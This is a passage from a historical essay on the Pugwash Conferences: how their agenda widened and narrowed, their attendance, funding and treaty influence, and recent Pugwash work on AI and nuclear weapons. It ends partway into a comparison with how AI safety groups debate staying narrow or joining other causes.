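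Rathjens also used medicine to bring together scientists from hostile countries. Pugwash held two workshops on public health and medical research in Havana, in October 1998 and February 2001. Rathjens chose the topic because Cuba was a leader in public health among developing countries, but his main purpose was to put Cuban scientists in touch with Americans. Afterwards Pugwash sent a short paper on the subject to every member of Congress, and American participants met several members to argue against the embargo on Cuba. The US government refused visas to three Cubans invited by Pugwash to join the Americans.

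The Havana workshops were a better use of a development topic than most of what Pugwash tried in the 1970s. They needed only two groups of doctors whose governments were not on good terms, so Pugwash's members did not have to know more about public health than the World Health Organization.

By 2000, Pugwash was again unsure of its direction. In its June newsletter, it announced a wide review of its priorities under the heading "New Directions for Pugwash". Rathjens had held two consultations on nuclear weapons that winter, and a committee of five, including Rotblat and Calogero, was examining how Pugwash worked. Members sent in dozens of replies to a survey. The Swedish arms control specialist Jan Prawitz commented that Pugwash paid too much attention to Russian and American arsenals. He wanted it to work with smaller countries on nuclear-weapon-free zones, which already covered more than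 half of the world's land. The theme of that summer's conference in Cambridge was "Eliminating the Causes of War", close to what Rotblat had proposed at Egham.

### La Jolla, 2002

About 225 people from 40 countries met at La Jolla, California, in August 2002 for a conference titled "Science, Sustainability, Security". Three of the six working groups dealt mainly with weapons: nuclear arms, missile defence and the use of space, and the danger of terrorists acquiring chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The others covered international governance, globalization and technology, and climate and energy. The formal agenda was nearly as wide as it had been in Munich.

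The participants also elected as president M. S. Swaminathan, an Indian plant geneticist who had helped bring the Green Revolution to India. He was the first president from a developing country, and he said this obliged him to speak about the threats that poverty, hunger and unemployment posed to human security. Yet his one practical proposal was Agenda 2005, a campaign to end the dangers of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for good. He wanted every country to approve the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force, by the manifesto's fiftieth anniversary in 2005.

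The goals for 2002 to 2007, which participants adopted at the same conference, had a similar balance. They began with nuclear weapons, which took up more than a third of the text, followed by chemical, biological and conventional weapons. Next came bringing together people from hostile countries, especially in South Asia, the Middle East and north-east Asia. Poverty, environmental damage and climate change followed, as conditions that were "deplorable in themselves" and also led to violence. The first was Alfvén's reason for working on these problems, which the drafters had accepted, and the second was the traditional one.

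Rathjens, who was stepping down, proposed stricter tests for choosing subjects. A subject should be important and concern more than one country. Pugwash should also have an advantage over similar organizations in dealing with it, a condition he said most of the Council rejected. He believed Pugwash had probably once led other private groups on nuclear weapons but no longer did, because the American and Russian academies of sciences could assemble better experts. He saw a clear advantage only in chemical and biological warfare.

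He also wanted Pugwash to look for what he called "knife-edge problems", where the two sides were so evenly matched that a small push might decide the matter within months or years. He excluded questions that would take decades, because world politics was too uncertain. This seems to rule out climate change, though not necessarily a single close vote on a climate treaty. The test was hard to apply. Rathjens had thought NATO enlargement was a knife-edge problem, but the Senate vote was not close.

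The nuclear working group reached a different conclusion from his. Its members described a debate that had begun after the Cold War. Some people wanted governments to commit to abolishing nuclear weapons. Others preferred to make them gradually less important in military planning, either because they wanted to keep a few or because they feared that talk of abolition would delay smaller steps. The second approach had seemed to work for several years, but its critics had warned that it could not last, since any change in politics might revive the arms race.

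By 2002 most of the group thought the critics were right. India and Pakistan had tested weapons in 1998 and were now confronting each other along their border. The United States had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and was considering new uses for nuclear weapons. A minority warned against exaggerating these events, because the number of deployed warheads was still falling. But several members pleaded for Pugwash to recommit to abolition and join a public campaign for it, and the group as a whole sympathized. The newsletter appeared with the cover title "The Nuclear Threat".

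### How the wider subjects faded

Environment and development stayed on the agenda for a time. Under Swaminathan, Pugwash still discussed human development and environmental change at its next conference, in Halifax, Nova Scotia (Pugwash, 2003). That May and June, the Argentine group held a workshop on economic and social inequality in Latin America. A 2005 workshop in South Africa, the third in a series called "Threats without Enemies", dealt with the effects of HIV/AIDS on security. But the newsletter that listed it had a special section on threats to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with meetings in Cairo, Tehran and New York (Pugwash, 2005).

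The decline therefore came mostly after 2005 and looks gradual. The next two presidents after Swaminathan, Jayantha Dhanapala and Sergio Duarte, had both run the United Nations' disarmament office. By 2025 the wider subjects had almost disappeared from the programme.

The most obvious explanation is the return of nuclear danger. Within a year of the La Jolla conference, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Members who wanted Pugwash to concentrate on weapons could now point to an existing danger.

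In December 2004 Pugwash also brought Kashmiri leaders from both sides of the line dividing Indian and Pakistani Kashmir to Kathmandu, with the co-operation of both governments. According to Pugwash, they had not been able to talk face to face in this way for decades. Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, the Italian physicist who had succeeded Rathjens, arranged the meeting. Pugwash had once provided this kind of service for Russians and Americans, and could do so with a small staff.

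The declining frequency of the conferences probably mattered too. Pugwash held about one a year until 2007, when it reached its 57th, but only six more in the next eighteen years. Specialists in nuclear and chemical weapons had workshops of their own, but discussion of the environment and development had depended on working groups at the annual conference, so it lost its regular venue.

Finally, other scientists had organized themselves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up two months after the Dagomys Declaration, soon had hundreds of researchers reviewing the evidence. Under a rule members adopted at Oxford in 1972, Pugwash was supposed to avoid subjects that conventional channels were already dealing with, and it had become hard to argue that climate change was not one of them. This reason applies less well to poverty, because many organizations were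 already working on it when Pugwash took it up.

The Council may never have decided to drop the environment, and none of these explanations requires that it did. The nuclear threat and the new regional work were enough to fill a small organization's time, and less frequent conferences made it easy to leave other subjects out.

### Hiroshima and the present programme

The 63rd conference, titled "Time for Peace, Dialogue and Nuclear Disarmament", met in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025, eighty years after the bombing. The Japan Times (2025) reported that about 190 people from around 40 countries and regions attended.

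The programme that Pugwash (2025) published shows how far regional dialogue had become the organisation's speciality. An Iranian deputy foreign minister and a retired Israeli colonel, formerly a deputy national security adviser, spoke in consecutive sessions on the Middle East. Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, shared a panel with a former Palestinian foreign minister, and a former Ukrainian foreign minister shared one with a Russian analyst. Two sessions touched on the environment: a briefing on the Fukushima nuclear accident and a lecture by the American climate scientist Alan Robock on the consequences of a nuclear war.

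In its statement afterwards, Pugwash (2025) discussed nuclear dangers, new technologies and regional conflicts. The Council mentioned carbon emissions once, saying that civilian nuclear energy could help reduce them. It did not mention hunger, population growth or economic development. At Dagomys the Council had called for a fairer world economy and less use of fossil fuels.

As of December 2026, Pugwash says its purpose is to reduce and eventually remove the danger of war and of "severe threats to humanity" from weapons of mass destruction and new technologies. It has four programmes: nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional security, and science and security. Its recent meetings fall well within them. In July 2026, twelve experts helped design a multi-year project on European security. In October, as part of that work, Pugwash held a webinar on northern Europe with specialists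 from Russia, the Nordic countries and other European states.

Pugwash still considers food and the environment, as part of a project on the effects of nuclear war. Members once discussed harvests because poor countries needed food, but their concern now is that a war between nuclear powers could ruin harvests. According to *Science and Security*, Pugwash's description of the programme, the aim is to study how the use of nuclear weapons would affect societies, economies and farming in different regions. Pugwash held a workshop on this in Stockholm on 12 June 2026 with its Finnish group and a disarmament project at the University of London, and published the papers in November as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

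### Artificial intelligence as a weapons question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the most prominent recent addition to Pugwash's agenda. In January 2025 Pugwash held a webinar on AI and nuclear weapons with the physicians' movement IPPNW and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was among the speakers, and the Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg, Secretary-General of Pugwash, moderated.

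At Hiroshima, a working group on new technologies discussed AI alongside quantum technology, weapons in space, and chemical and biological weapons. *Working Group 6 Report* (Ibbotson and Bordin, 2025) recorded that participants wanted to understand how armed forces use different kinds of AI in nuclear systems before recommending rules. They also asked what people mean when they call for a "human in the loop". The Council also favoured understanding these uses before recommending rules. It added that AI might help someone discover new poisons or misuse synthetic biology, which would concern the two treaties that Pugwash had worked on for decades.

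On 13 July 2026, Pugwash brought together 20 specialists in computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry in Rome. *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* summarizes their views without committing Pugwash to them. The participants thought that a person who approves an AI system's recommendation may have little real control, because the system may already have selected the information, framed the options and used up most of the time. To have real control, a commander would need to understand the system, have a separate assessment to compare with its output, and have enough time and authority to reject that output. They wanted governments to agree early that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody could yet verify such a promise.

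The participants recommended regulating the military uses of AI, not all AI development. They doubted that one treaty or institution would be enough, because AI is a general-purpose technology and private companies do much of the work. Limiting the recommendation to military uses suits an organization that knows about weapons, but the limit may be hard to keep. The participants warned that armed forces can adapt civilian systems for intelligence and military decisions. Assessing the reliability of such a system requires asking how the company built it. The participants also listed a global industry association for AI safety as an option for future work, which would reach well beyond nuclear weapons.

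The next day, the larger *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) opened at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome, with Pugwash as one of its organizing partners. Hallberg told the assembly that AI could improve lives in countless ways but could also magnify global risks without effective governance. In its closing declaration, the assembly called the race to develop AI as dangerous as the nuclear arms race. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported that the assembly urged world leaders to halt both. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, described its main demand more narrowly, as a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations.

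The assembly therefore treated AI partly as a danger in its own right, but it was not a Pugwash body. Pugwash's own programme lists AI with quantum technology, synthetic biology and new materials as technologies that affect weapons and the stability of relations between states. Students have approached the subject more broadly. British Pugwash advertised a discussion at the University of Warwick, "Artificial Intelligence: An Existential Threat?", which its student group there organized with the philosophy society. The Council has so far kept to threats that involve weapons, but its present statement of purpose would allow it to take up that question, since "severe threats to humanity" from emerging technologies need not involve a weapon.

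## Did the wider agenda bring members, money or influence?

Members who wanted a wide agenda could argue that it brought in people and money when nuclear war drew less attention, while those who wanted a narrow one could argue that it reduced Pugwash's influence on nuclear arms control, where it had the most expertise. Attendance lists, grant records and the history of a few treaties allow a rough check of both claims.

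### Attendance and membership

The quinquennial conferences are designed to be larger than the annual ones, so it makes sense to compare attendance only within each type. The quinquennial ones drew 175 people in 1962 and 180 in 1967, according to a table that Alfvén attached to his 1971 lecture. Attendance rose to 223 in Munich in 1977 and 274 in Berlin in 1992, then fell to about 225 at La Jolla in 2002.

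Pugwash had therefore reached an attendance of 175 before it held any conference on development. Fifteen years later, after Pugwash had added several new subjects, the Munich conference drew only 27 per cent more people. La Jolla had nearly as wide an agenda as Munich and about the same attendance. In 2025, when Pugwash had almost dropped development and the environment, about 190 people went to Hiroshima, slightly more than attended in 1967.

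Alfvén's table also covers the annual conferences, and here the development meetings were no more popular than the others. Udaipur, Venice and Addis Ababa, which gave much of their time to development or scientific co-operation, drew an average of 62 people between 1964 and 1966. Karlovy Vary and Sopot, which were mainly about disarmament and security, drew an average of about 72. (Alfvén gave 63 for Addis Ababa, where Pugwash's own list has 86 names, probably because he left out observers. Using the longer list makes the two averages almost equal.)

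Attendance over the next few years better supports the case for a wide agenda. The four annual conferences from 1968 to 1971 had an average attendance of 94, and all of them had development or population on the programme. The 1970 Stanford symposium on development drew 48 people from 16 countries, more than any of the other 13 symposia Alfvén listed.

But attendance also depended on how many people the committee invited and how many the hosts could afford, so a larger conference does not necessarily show that more scientists were interested. In 1967 Pugwash was also planning to raise more money for the fares of scientists from small and poor countries, which would have increased attendance whatever the agenda.

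Total membership grew much faster than attendance. It had passed 1,000 by 1977. In June 1987 Dorothy Hodgkin, the British chemist who was then president of Pugwash, put it at about 2,200 people from 85 countries, and by 1997 it had reached about 2,800, from 107 countries. Since nobody had to renew a membership, the total was almost bound to rise. Much of the increase between 1977 and 1987 also came while Pugwash was concentrating on weapons. Part of the later rise in the number of countries came from the breakup of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia into more than 20 states.

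In a prize acceptance speech in Athens, which Pugwash printed in its newsletter, Hodgkin suggested that new participants might have widened the agenda, rather than the wider agenda attracting them. She said that as the number of participants grew, so did the number of problems they considered. This is plausible, since newcomers bring their own interests and some of them end up on committees. Either explanation would produce the same statistics.

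The wider agenda probably changed who came more than how many came. In July 1964, a few months after Udaipur, Pugwash printed an article on what social scientists could contribute, and by 1971 Alfvén was reporting that more biologists and social scientists were taking an active part. According to figures Lindop presented at Rehovot, physical scientists fell from 60 to 30 per cent of newcomers. If those percentages apply to London in 1962 and Munich in 1977, and newcomers made up the same proportion of both conferences, Munich would have brought in about a third fewer new physical scientists than London, although it was the larger meeting. Some of the social scientists who replaced them worked on arms control, so the new subjects explain only part of the change.

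The best evidence that the wider agenda attracted people concerns students. Pugwash decided to set up a student network in 1970, and Pugwash (2007) credited its survival "in no small part" to its ability to bring in younger people. In its report on a 1994 conference, Student Pugwash USA listed programmes on energy, bioethics, population, computers and science education as well as peace and security. This range gave biology students more reason to attend than a conference on missiles alone would have. But relatively few students attended the main conferences. At Egham in 1990, regular participants outnumbered students and young scientists by more than six to one.

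*Participants in the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs meetings, 1957–2007* (Butcher, Milne and Vaughn, 2007) contains the lists a historian would need to count how many people returned.

### Barnaby's warning

In 1987, Frank Barnaby judged in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* that Pugwash had already begun to fade. He was a British nuclear physicist who had worked for Pugwash in the late 1960s and then run SIPRI for ten years. He thought most international institutions served their purpose well for 10 to 15 years, then declined but lingered, and that the most successful ones lingered longest. Pugwash was failing to attract young scientists, and he expected it to end as a result.

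Barnaby gave elitism as one reason. Of the world's 2.5 million research scientists, he wrote, only about 1,000 had ever been to a Pugwash conference. His figure is less than half of Hodgkin's from the same summer, perhaps because she counted everyone who had come to any Pugwash meeting, including the workshops. Both figures are a tiny share of the profession. But Pugwash wanted people whom governments would listen to and had never tried to recruit scientists in general, so a thousand could be enough.

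Barnaby's complaint about age was more serious, because influential people retire. Pugwash's leaders were much more cheerful. Kaplan wrote in the July 1987 newsletter that thirty was often an age of "full vigour combined with maturity", and reported three awards within a month. Awards tend to honour past work, so they did not answer Barnaby's complaint. The student network was a better answer, and Pugwash still exists 39 years after his article.

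Pugwash's work after 1987 counts against Barnaby's view. Its chemical weapons specialists were then entering their most useful years, and it later found a new role in places such as Kashmir. Its survival does not quite refute him, because he expected successful institutions to linger. He was right that Pugwash had not achieved nuclear disarmament, but that is a very high standard to judge it by.

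Barnaby did not blame the wider agenda for the decline. He mentioned only that Pugwash had "recently" added development, though he said this more than twenty years after Udaipur. He had worked at Pugwash, so his calling the change recent suggests that development had not altered its reputation very much.

### Did Pugwash widen its agenda during nuclear lulls?

If Pugwash added subjects to keep itself going, it should have done so mainly when nuclear war was drawing less attention. The small meetings are useful for checking this because each had one subject, while the annual conferences usually had several. The table uses the titles of the workshops, symposia and study groups listed by Butcher and colleagues to sort them by subject, counting foreign debt as development. A few titles could fit more than one subject.

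| Period | Small meetings | On development, population, energy or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–62 | 5 | 0 |
| 1962–67 | 12 | 0 |
| 1967–72 | 19 | 3 |
| 1972–77 | 18 | 5 |
| 1977–82 | 30 | 4 |
| 1982–87 | 27 | 1 |
| 1987–92 | 40 | 4 |
| 1992–October 1996 | 25 | 3 |

The share was highest, at just over a quarter, during the détente of the mid-1970s. The four meetings in the next period had all taken place by March 1979. Pugwash then held no small meeting on these subjects for almost eight years, until a symposium on foreign debt in Lima in February 1987. During that gap, as the superpowers quarrelled over missiles in Europe, it held 14 workshops on nuclear forces. Pugwash returned to the wider subjects as the superpowers began to make progress on disarmament.

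The development conferences also fit the idea that Pugwash widened its agenda during lulls in the Cold War, since Udaipur came less than six months after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But its work on chemical and biological weapons does not. Pugwash first took up these weapons in August 1959, nine months after Khrushchev had started a crisis over Berlin, and its chemical workshops continued through the détente of the 1970s and the alarm of the early 1980s.

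The years after the Soviet collapse fit this pattern only partly. They were the deepest lull of all, yet only about one small meeting in eight was on the wider subjects. These included a workshop in 1995 on whether to create a World Energy Organization and one in 1996 on putting the climate convention into effect. Many members with time to spare preferred to work on other wars rather than on other kinds of problem, and most of the programme dealt with the new treaties, the nuclear weapons complexes of Russia and the United States, and regional and ethnic conflicts.

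Lulls in attention to nuclear war also coincided with other changes that could have widened the agenda. Dozens of colonies became independent in the early 1960s and soon made up a large part of the United Nations. At least four of the nine small meetings on development and energy between 1972 and 1979 prepared for United Nations negotiations or conferences. Pugwash might have held these meetings even if nuclear war had been drawing more attention, though finding the time would have been harder.

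The table also shows that most of the additional small meetings after 1977 were about weapons and security. The total rose from 18 to 30, while the number on the wider subjects fell by one. A wide agenda may have helped to fill the quieter years, but Pugwash was busier when governments were frightened and busiest when they were ready to disarm.

### Who paid

Cyrus Eaton, Pugwash's first patron, wanted a wider programme from the start. According to *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, a history based partly on his private papers, he hoped to bring in non-scientists and link the conferences to his own broader series. The scientists in charge preferred low-key statements on a narrower range of issues, and later stopped asking him for money.

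The American group had little money. Holden Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes figures from its accounts, taken from a review that his foundation had supported. In 1963 the group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, but it usually had about half that. In 1964 it took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. By October 1965 it faced a shortfall of about $9,000. The Ford Foundation then began to give substantial support, at one point about $20,000 a year.

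The Ford Foundation was also paying for a narrower project, in which a group of Americans led by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty met Soviet scientists to discuss arms control. *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's files, dates the Ford money from 1963. At least one large foundation was therefore still willing to support talks about nuclear weapons after the test ban, when public alarm had eased.

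Development brought the Americans some money soon afterwards. In November 1967 Feld told past participants that two three-year foundation grants, which had covered most of the group's costs, had ended. The group had also received "very generous aid" from funds that the American Academy had obtained to start studies of development. This is the clearest case of a new subject bringing money to Pugwash, and the money came when the group badly needed it.

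Feld did not say how much money this was, and he still had to look for new sources of continuing support, including for small conferences on arms control. Money raised for development also came with a condition, since it could not be used for other purposes. Alfvén wrote in 1971 that Pugwash could accept only money "without any strings", which was one reason its finances were so precarious.

Far larger sums for development went to the insect centre in Nairobi and the foundation in Stockholm, just as Swedish money for research on biological weapons had gone to SIPRI. This helped the work, but Pugwash's own office got little of the money.

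Public alarm about nuclear war did not make Pugwash financially secure either. In 1987, after several years of huge protests against the arms race, it was still trying to build an endowment of $3 million. Kaplan put the prize money into it and admitted the goal was "still a long way off". One of the prizes, from the Onassis Foundation, was for contributions to the preservation of man and his environment, though Hodgkin spent most of her speech in Athens on nuclear weapons. The following July, Pugwash announced that rising printing and postage costs had forced it to stop sending free newsletters to anyone who had not attended a meeting in the previous five years.

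Then the Cold War ended, and Calogero reported that funders were losing interest. In October 1990 he wrote in the Pugwash newsletter that some of them were questioning whether it was still useful, because they thought peace had broken out. Others preferred causes that were more in fashion. He named the environment and poverty as two such causes that Pugwash also worked on. (He admitted to being rather inept at raising money, so some of the difficulty may have been his.)

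If funders were moving to the environment and poverty, a wide agenda should have become an advantage. The record of Pugwash's largest known American donor gives little sign of that. MacArthur Foundation's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a list of grants to the international body, has nine between 1991 and 2005, worth $2,875,000:

| Stated purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
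| Conferences, workshops and the secretariat in general | $1,550,000 | 54% |
| Weapons and international security | $1,275,000 | 44% |
| A conference and a workshop on public health in developing countries | $50,000 | 2% |

The foundation was generous when Calogero expected trouble, giving $500,000 in 1992 to cover two years and then $350,000 every two years for the rest of the decade. Separately, MacArthur Foundation records list $825,000 in grants for the American committee between 1989 and 2000, none specifically for development or the environment.

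More than half of the international money was not tied to a subject. Pugwash could have used some of it for the wider subjects, and it held workshops on energy and climate in the mid-1990s while MacArthur was helping to pay for the secretariat. A funder may also like an organization's broad interests without naming them in the grant. But from 2000 MacArthur gave more precise reasons for its support, citing nuclear weapons, the chemical and biological treaties, and regional security. Pugwash already had a Nobel Prize for its nuclear work and a long record on chemical and biological weapons.

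Depending on one cause is also risky, as arms control groups learned in 2021, when the MacArthur Foundation told them it would leave the nuclear field. It had been giving the field about $20 million a year, according to *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, published by Inside Philanthropy. John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, said his organization would lose $335,000 a year. Working on a second subject might have given such groups another source of money, if they were good enough at it to win grants. Pugwash had less to lose by then, because the last large MacArthur grant to its international office was in 2005.

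Recent donors have again paid for Pugwash's traditional work. Carnegie Corporation's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2023) describes a grant for dialogues on reducing nuclear risks, which Carnegie's records put at $200,000. The latest entry in the MacArthur Foundation's *U.S. Pugwash* is $45,000 in 2025 to help young people attend a conference in Japan. Carnegie Corporation's *US Pugwash* (2025), which announced two years of general support that December, does mention a newer subject, threats from advanced technologies. Those technologies are close to Pugwash's existing work, as chemical weapons were in 1959.

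### Organizations with a wider public

Other scientists' groups have focused more on the environment than Pugwash has. The Union of Concerned Scientists began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969. Its founders wanted to turn research away from military technology and towards environmental and social problems, so it never had to add the environment to an existing nuclear programme. It later became well known for its work on both climate change and nuclear weapons. Much of its money comes from members of the public.

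The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is closer to Pugwash in origin. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb in Chicago founded it in 1945, and Rabinowitch edited it for many years while helping to run Pugwash. In 2007 it began considering climate change when setting its Doomsday Clock, which represents how close humanity is to catastrophe. Anyone who worries about the climate can read the magazine or give it money.

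Pugwash had no public membership, so a reader in the same position could do very little for it. The Americans raised $425 in 1965 and $985 in 1966 by appealing to their own past participants. The Federation of American Scientists, an American lobbying group chaired by Meselson, had 5,000 members in 1987, more than twice the number of people Pugwash had brought together from 85 countries in thirty years.

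This helps to explain why new subjects brought Pugwash so little money. Public concern about pollution or climate change can bring an organization donations, but to collect them Pugwash would have had to publicize its work much more. It valued its privacy more than the donations, because publicity might have made Soviet officials and Western advisers less willing to talk freely.

### The missile treaty as a benchmark

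Pugwash's influence is harder to measure than its grants. One of the better cases for its influence on nuclear arms control is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each. The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig used the treaty as the test case in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996), a study of natural scientists as political actors. He examined Pugwash together with the smaller US–Soviet group under Doty.

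Scientists had to persuade governments that defending a country against missiles can, counterintuitively, make it less safe. If one side builds defences, the other can add missiles to overwhelm them, and both end up spending more. Defences might also tempt a government to strike first, because they would then have to stop only the few enemy missiles that survived. Jack Ruina, an American electrical engineer, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at Udaipur in January 1964. Many Soviet participants were sceptical. In July 1968 Pugwash held a symposium on the subject in Denmark, with 27 people from 12 countries, and official talks began the next year.

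Karnofsky found the case for Pugwash's influence fairly strong, partly because people closely involved in the negotiations credited its conferences directly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Pugwash Conferences* also describes Pugwash's contribution to several treaties, including this one, as vital. The academy was home to the American Pugwash committee for many years, so its opinion is less independent.

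George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, was more cautious in a paper for the Munich conference. He wrote that Pugwash's proposals had often come before similar but more hesitant steps by governments. This is weak evidence of influence, since governments could have had the same ideas independently. He also described other reasons for the treaty. The first American plan to defend cities had met strong public opposition, its successor had passed the Senate by a single vote, and the Soviet Union had stopped work on its Moscow system well before completing it.

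Pugwash probably deserves some of the credit for changing Soviet minds, though Doty's group does too. The treaty was also a limited success. Five years later, by Kistiakowsky's figures, the United States had nearly 9,000 strategic warheads deployed and the Soviet Union about 3,500, and both were still adding more.

Four conditions seem to have helped the scientists: they understood the technology, negotiators in official talks could use their arguments, another institution had money for regular meetings, and the discussions lasted about eight years. The table shows whether the same conditions held for the subjects Pugwash added.

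| Work | Special knowledge | Official talks | Funded partner | Main years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence (benchmark) | Strong | From 1969 | Doty's group | 1964–72 | Some credit for the treaty |
| Biological weapons | Strong | From 1968 | SIPRI | 1964–72 | Possible credit for the ban |
| Chemical weapons | Strong | Serious from 1984 | SIPRI, for some projects | 1974–92 | Good claim to have helped with inspections |
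| Research bodies in Nairobi and Stockholm | Good, on running research | None | Academies, governments | 1965–72 | Two new institutions |
| Technology and science policy | Mixed | UNCTAD; Vienna, 1979 | None | 1974–80 | Some wording in drafts, little in practice |
| Population | Good only on contraception | Bucharest, 1974 | None | 1970–72 | None visible |
| Environment | Weak, except where it overlapped with weapons | Stockholm, 1972; later climate talks | None | Intermittent from 1971 | None visible |

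The more successful cases differed from the others most clearly in having a partner with its own money. Official talks made less difference. There were talks on technology transfer, population and the environment, but Pugwash got little from them. The founders of the two research bodies needed no talks because they could go ahead without a treaty.

That may partly be a result of success, since foundations and governments prefer to back projects that already look promising. The conditions also tend to occur together, because people who know a subject well attract partners more easily, and a partner's money makes it easier to continue for years. Seven cases are too few to show which condition mattered most.

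Pugwash could at least build up knowledge. Its chemical weapons group worked on inspections for ten years before serious negotiations began, so it was ready for them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences*, the chemical and biological workshops of the early 2000s met twice a year and included official negotiators and people from industry. The population group, by contrast, met at two or three annual conferences, made some recommendations and moved on. Pugwash might have had more influence on population if it had worked on the subject for twenty years, but it could not have done that for every subject it discussed at Munich.

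### Did the new subjects cost it influence on nuclear weapons?

The missile treaty shows that Pugwash could widen its agenda and still influence nuclear policy. Ruina and Gell-Mann presented their paper at a conference that also called for more aid to poor countries, and the treaty came after Pugwash had been adding subjects for eight years.

Pugwash's own list of achievements gives less support to the case for a wide agenda. In a statement for its thirtieth anniversary in 1987, printed in its newsletter, twelve of its leaders and friends said it had contributed to the test ban, the biological weapons ban, the agreements limiting long-range missiles, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. They did not mention the Nairobi centre or the Stockholm foundation, two of the most concrete results of the wider agenda. On poor countries, they said only that Pugwash had "attempted" to deal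 with their problems as a way of preventing crises. An anniversary statement written in a decade of nuclear alarm was likely to stress weapons, but it is still odd that this one left out the centre and the foundation.

Pugwash's influence in Moscow may also have peaked in the 1980s. According to the review that Karnofsky quotes, Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists were crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Two of his advisers, Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had attended its conferences. Pugwash was concentrating on weapons at the time, which fits the argument for a narrow agenda. But it also had a Soviet leader who wanted to listen, which was not a result of its agenda.

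The best evidence that the wider agenda had a drawback comes from the 1970s. Between the Oxford conference in September 1972 and the end of 1979, Pugwash held nine small meetings on development and energy and seven on chemical weapons, but only four with titles about nuclear weapons or nuclear war. Those four dealt with complete nuclear disarmament, the nuclear fuel cycle, nuclear-weapon-free zones and the danger of war by the year 2000. American and Soviet negotiators were working on SALT II for almost all of this period, but Pugwash held no workshop devoted to the missiles they were discussing.

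Members did discuss them every year at the annual conferences, and Doty's group was still meeting for part of the period. The two governments were also talking directly, so they had less need of scientists as go-betweens. Another workshop might have made no difference to a treaty that the US Senate never voted on. But Nalecz complained of dissipated effort during these years, and the list of meetings partly supports his complaint.

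## The same choice for AI safety groups

Groups that try to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI have to decide, as Pugwash did, how many other subjects to take on. They mainly fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or that someone will use such systems to kill huge numbers of people. But AI also affects jobs, children, privacy, warfare and the towns where companies build the data centres that run it.

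The best-known text of these groups is even narrower than the 1955 manifesto. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which leading researchers and company heads signed in May 2023, is a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explained that people were discussing many AI risks but still found it hard to raise the most severe ones.

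The subjects a group might add differ in how they relate to that aim. A biological weapon made with AI's help could cause the same kind of catastrophe. Mass unemployment might contribute to one indirectly, by concentrating power in a few companies that nobody else can restrain. Deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings of real people, do harm whether or not they affect the risk of extinction.

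### The case for staying narrow

In September 2025, the commentator Anton Leicht made a detailed case for a narrow agenda in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Safety advocates had won few recent political fights, and some wanted to build a popular movement. Leicht thought the arguments about losing control of AI were too complicated to attract a crowd, so organizers would have to appeal to people's fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, or to their dislike of technology companies. He expected these causes to take over the movement because they are politically more attractive than AI safety.

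He also thought a movement would struggle to change its policies. AI develops so fast that a useful rule may soon be obsolete. Some advocates had wanted special rules for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a limit Leicht considered basically unworkable by 2025. Experts can drop such a demand, but a movement's supporters may see that as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could judge their success by the number of deaths. AI safety campaigners have no comparable measure of the risk of extinction.

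Leicht's last worry was credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strip a bill of a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believed they did so partly because the public opposition looked genuine, and that they could have dismissed it more easily if safety funders had organized it.

Leicht still wanted people to work on the other subjects, but in separate organizations that each represented one group. His example was Encode, a youth organization that had worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. This is close to how Pugwash handled chemical weapons.

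Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. When asked what would happen if the coalition that won such a ban went on to attack other technologies, he said ControlAI kept its message on superintelligence, "rather than omnicause anti-technologism", partly to avoid this. He also said it would be completely fine to wind ControlAI down after a victory. Calogero had said much the same of Pugwash in 1990. Miotti has a clearer test of when the work is done, though he added that somebody would have to keep enforcing the ban.

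### The case for joining other causes

Several campaigners made the opposite case in an April 2026 Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are people outside the field). Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argued that safety advocates would never match the industry's money and influence without allies who had power of their own. An industry-backed network of political committees had reported raising more than $75 million. In March, a protest against the AI race outside the AI company Anthropic's offices had drawn a couple of hundred people at most.

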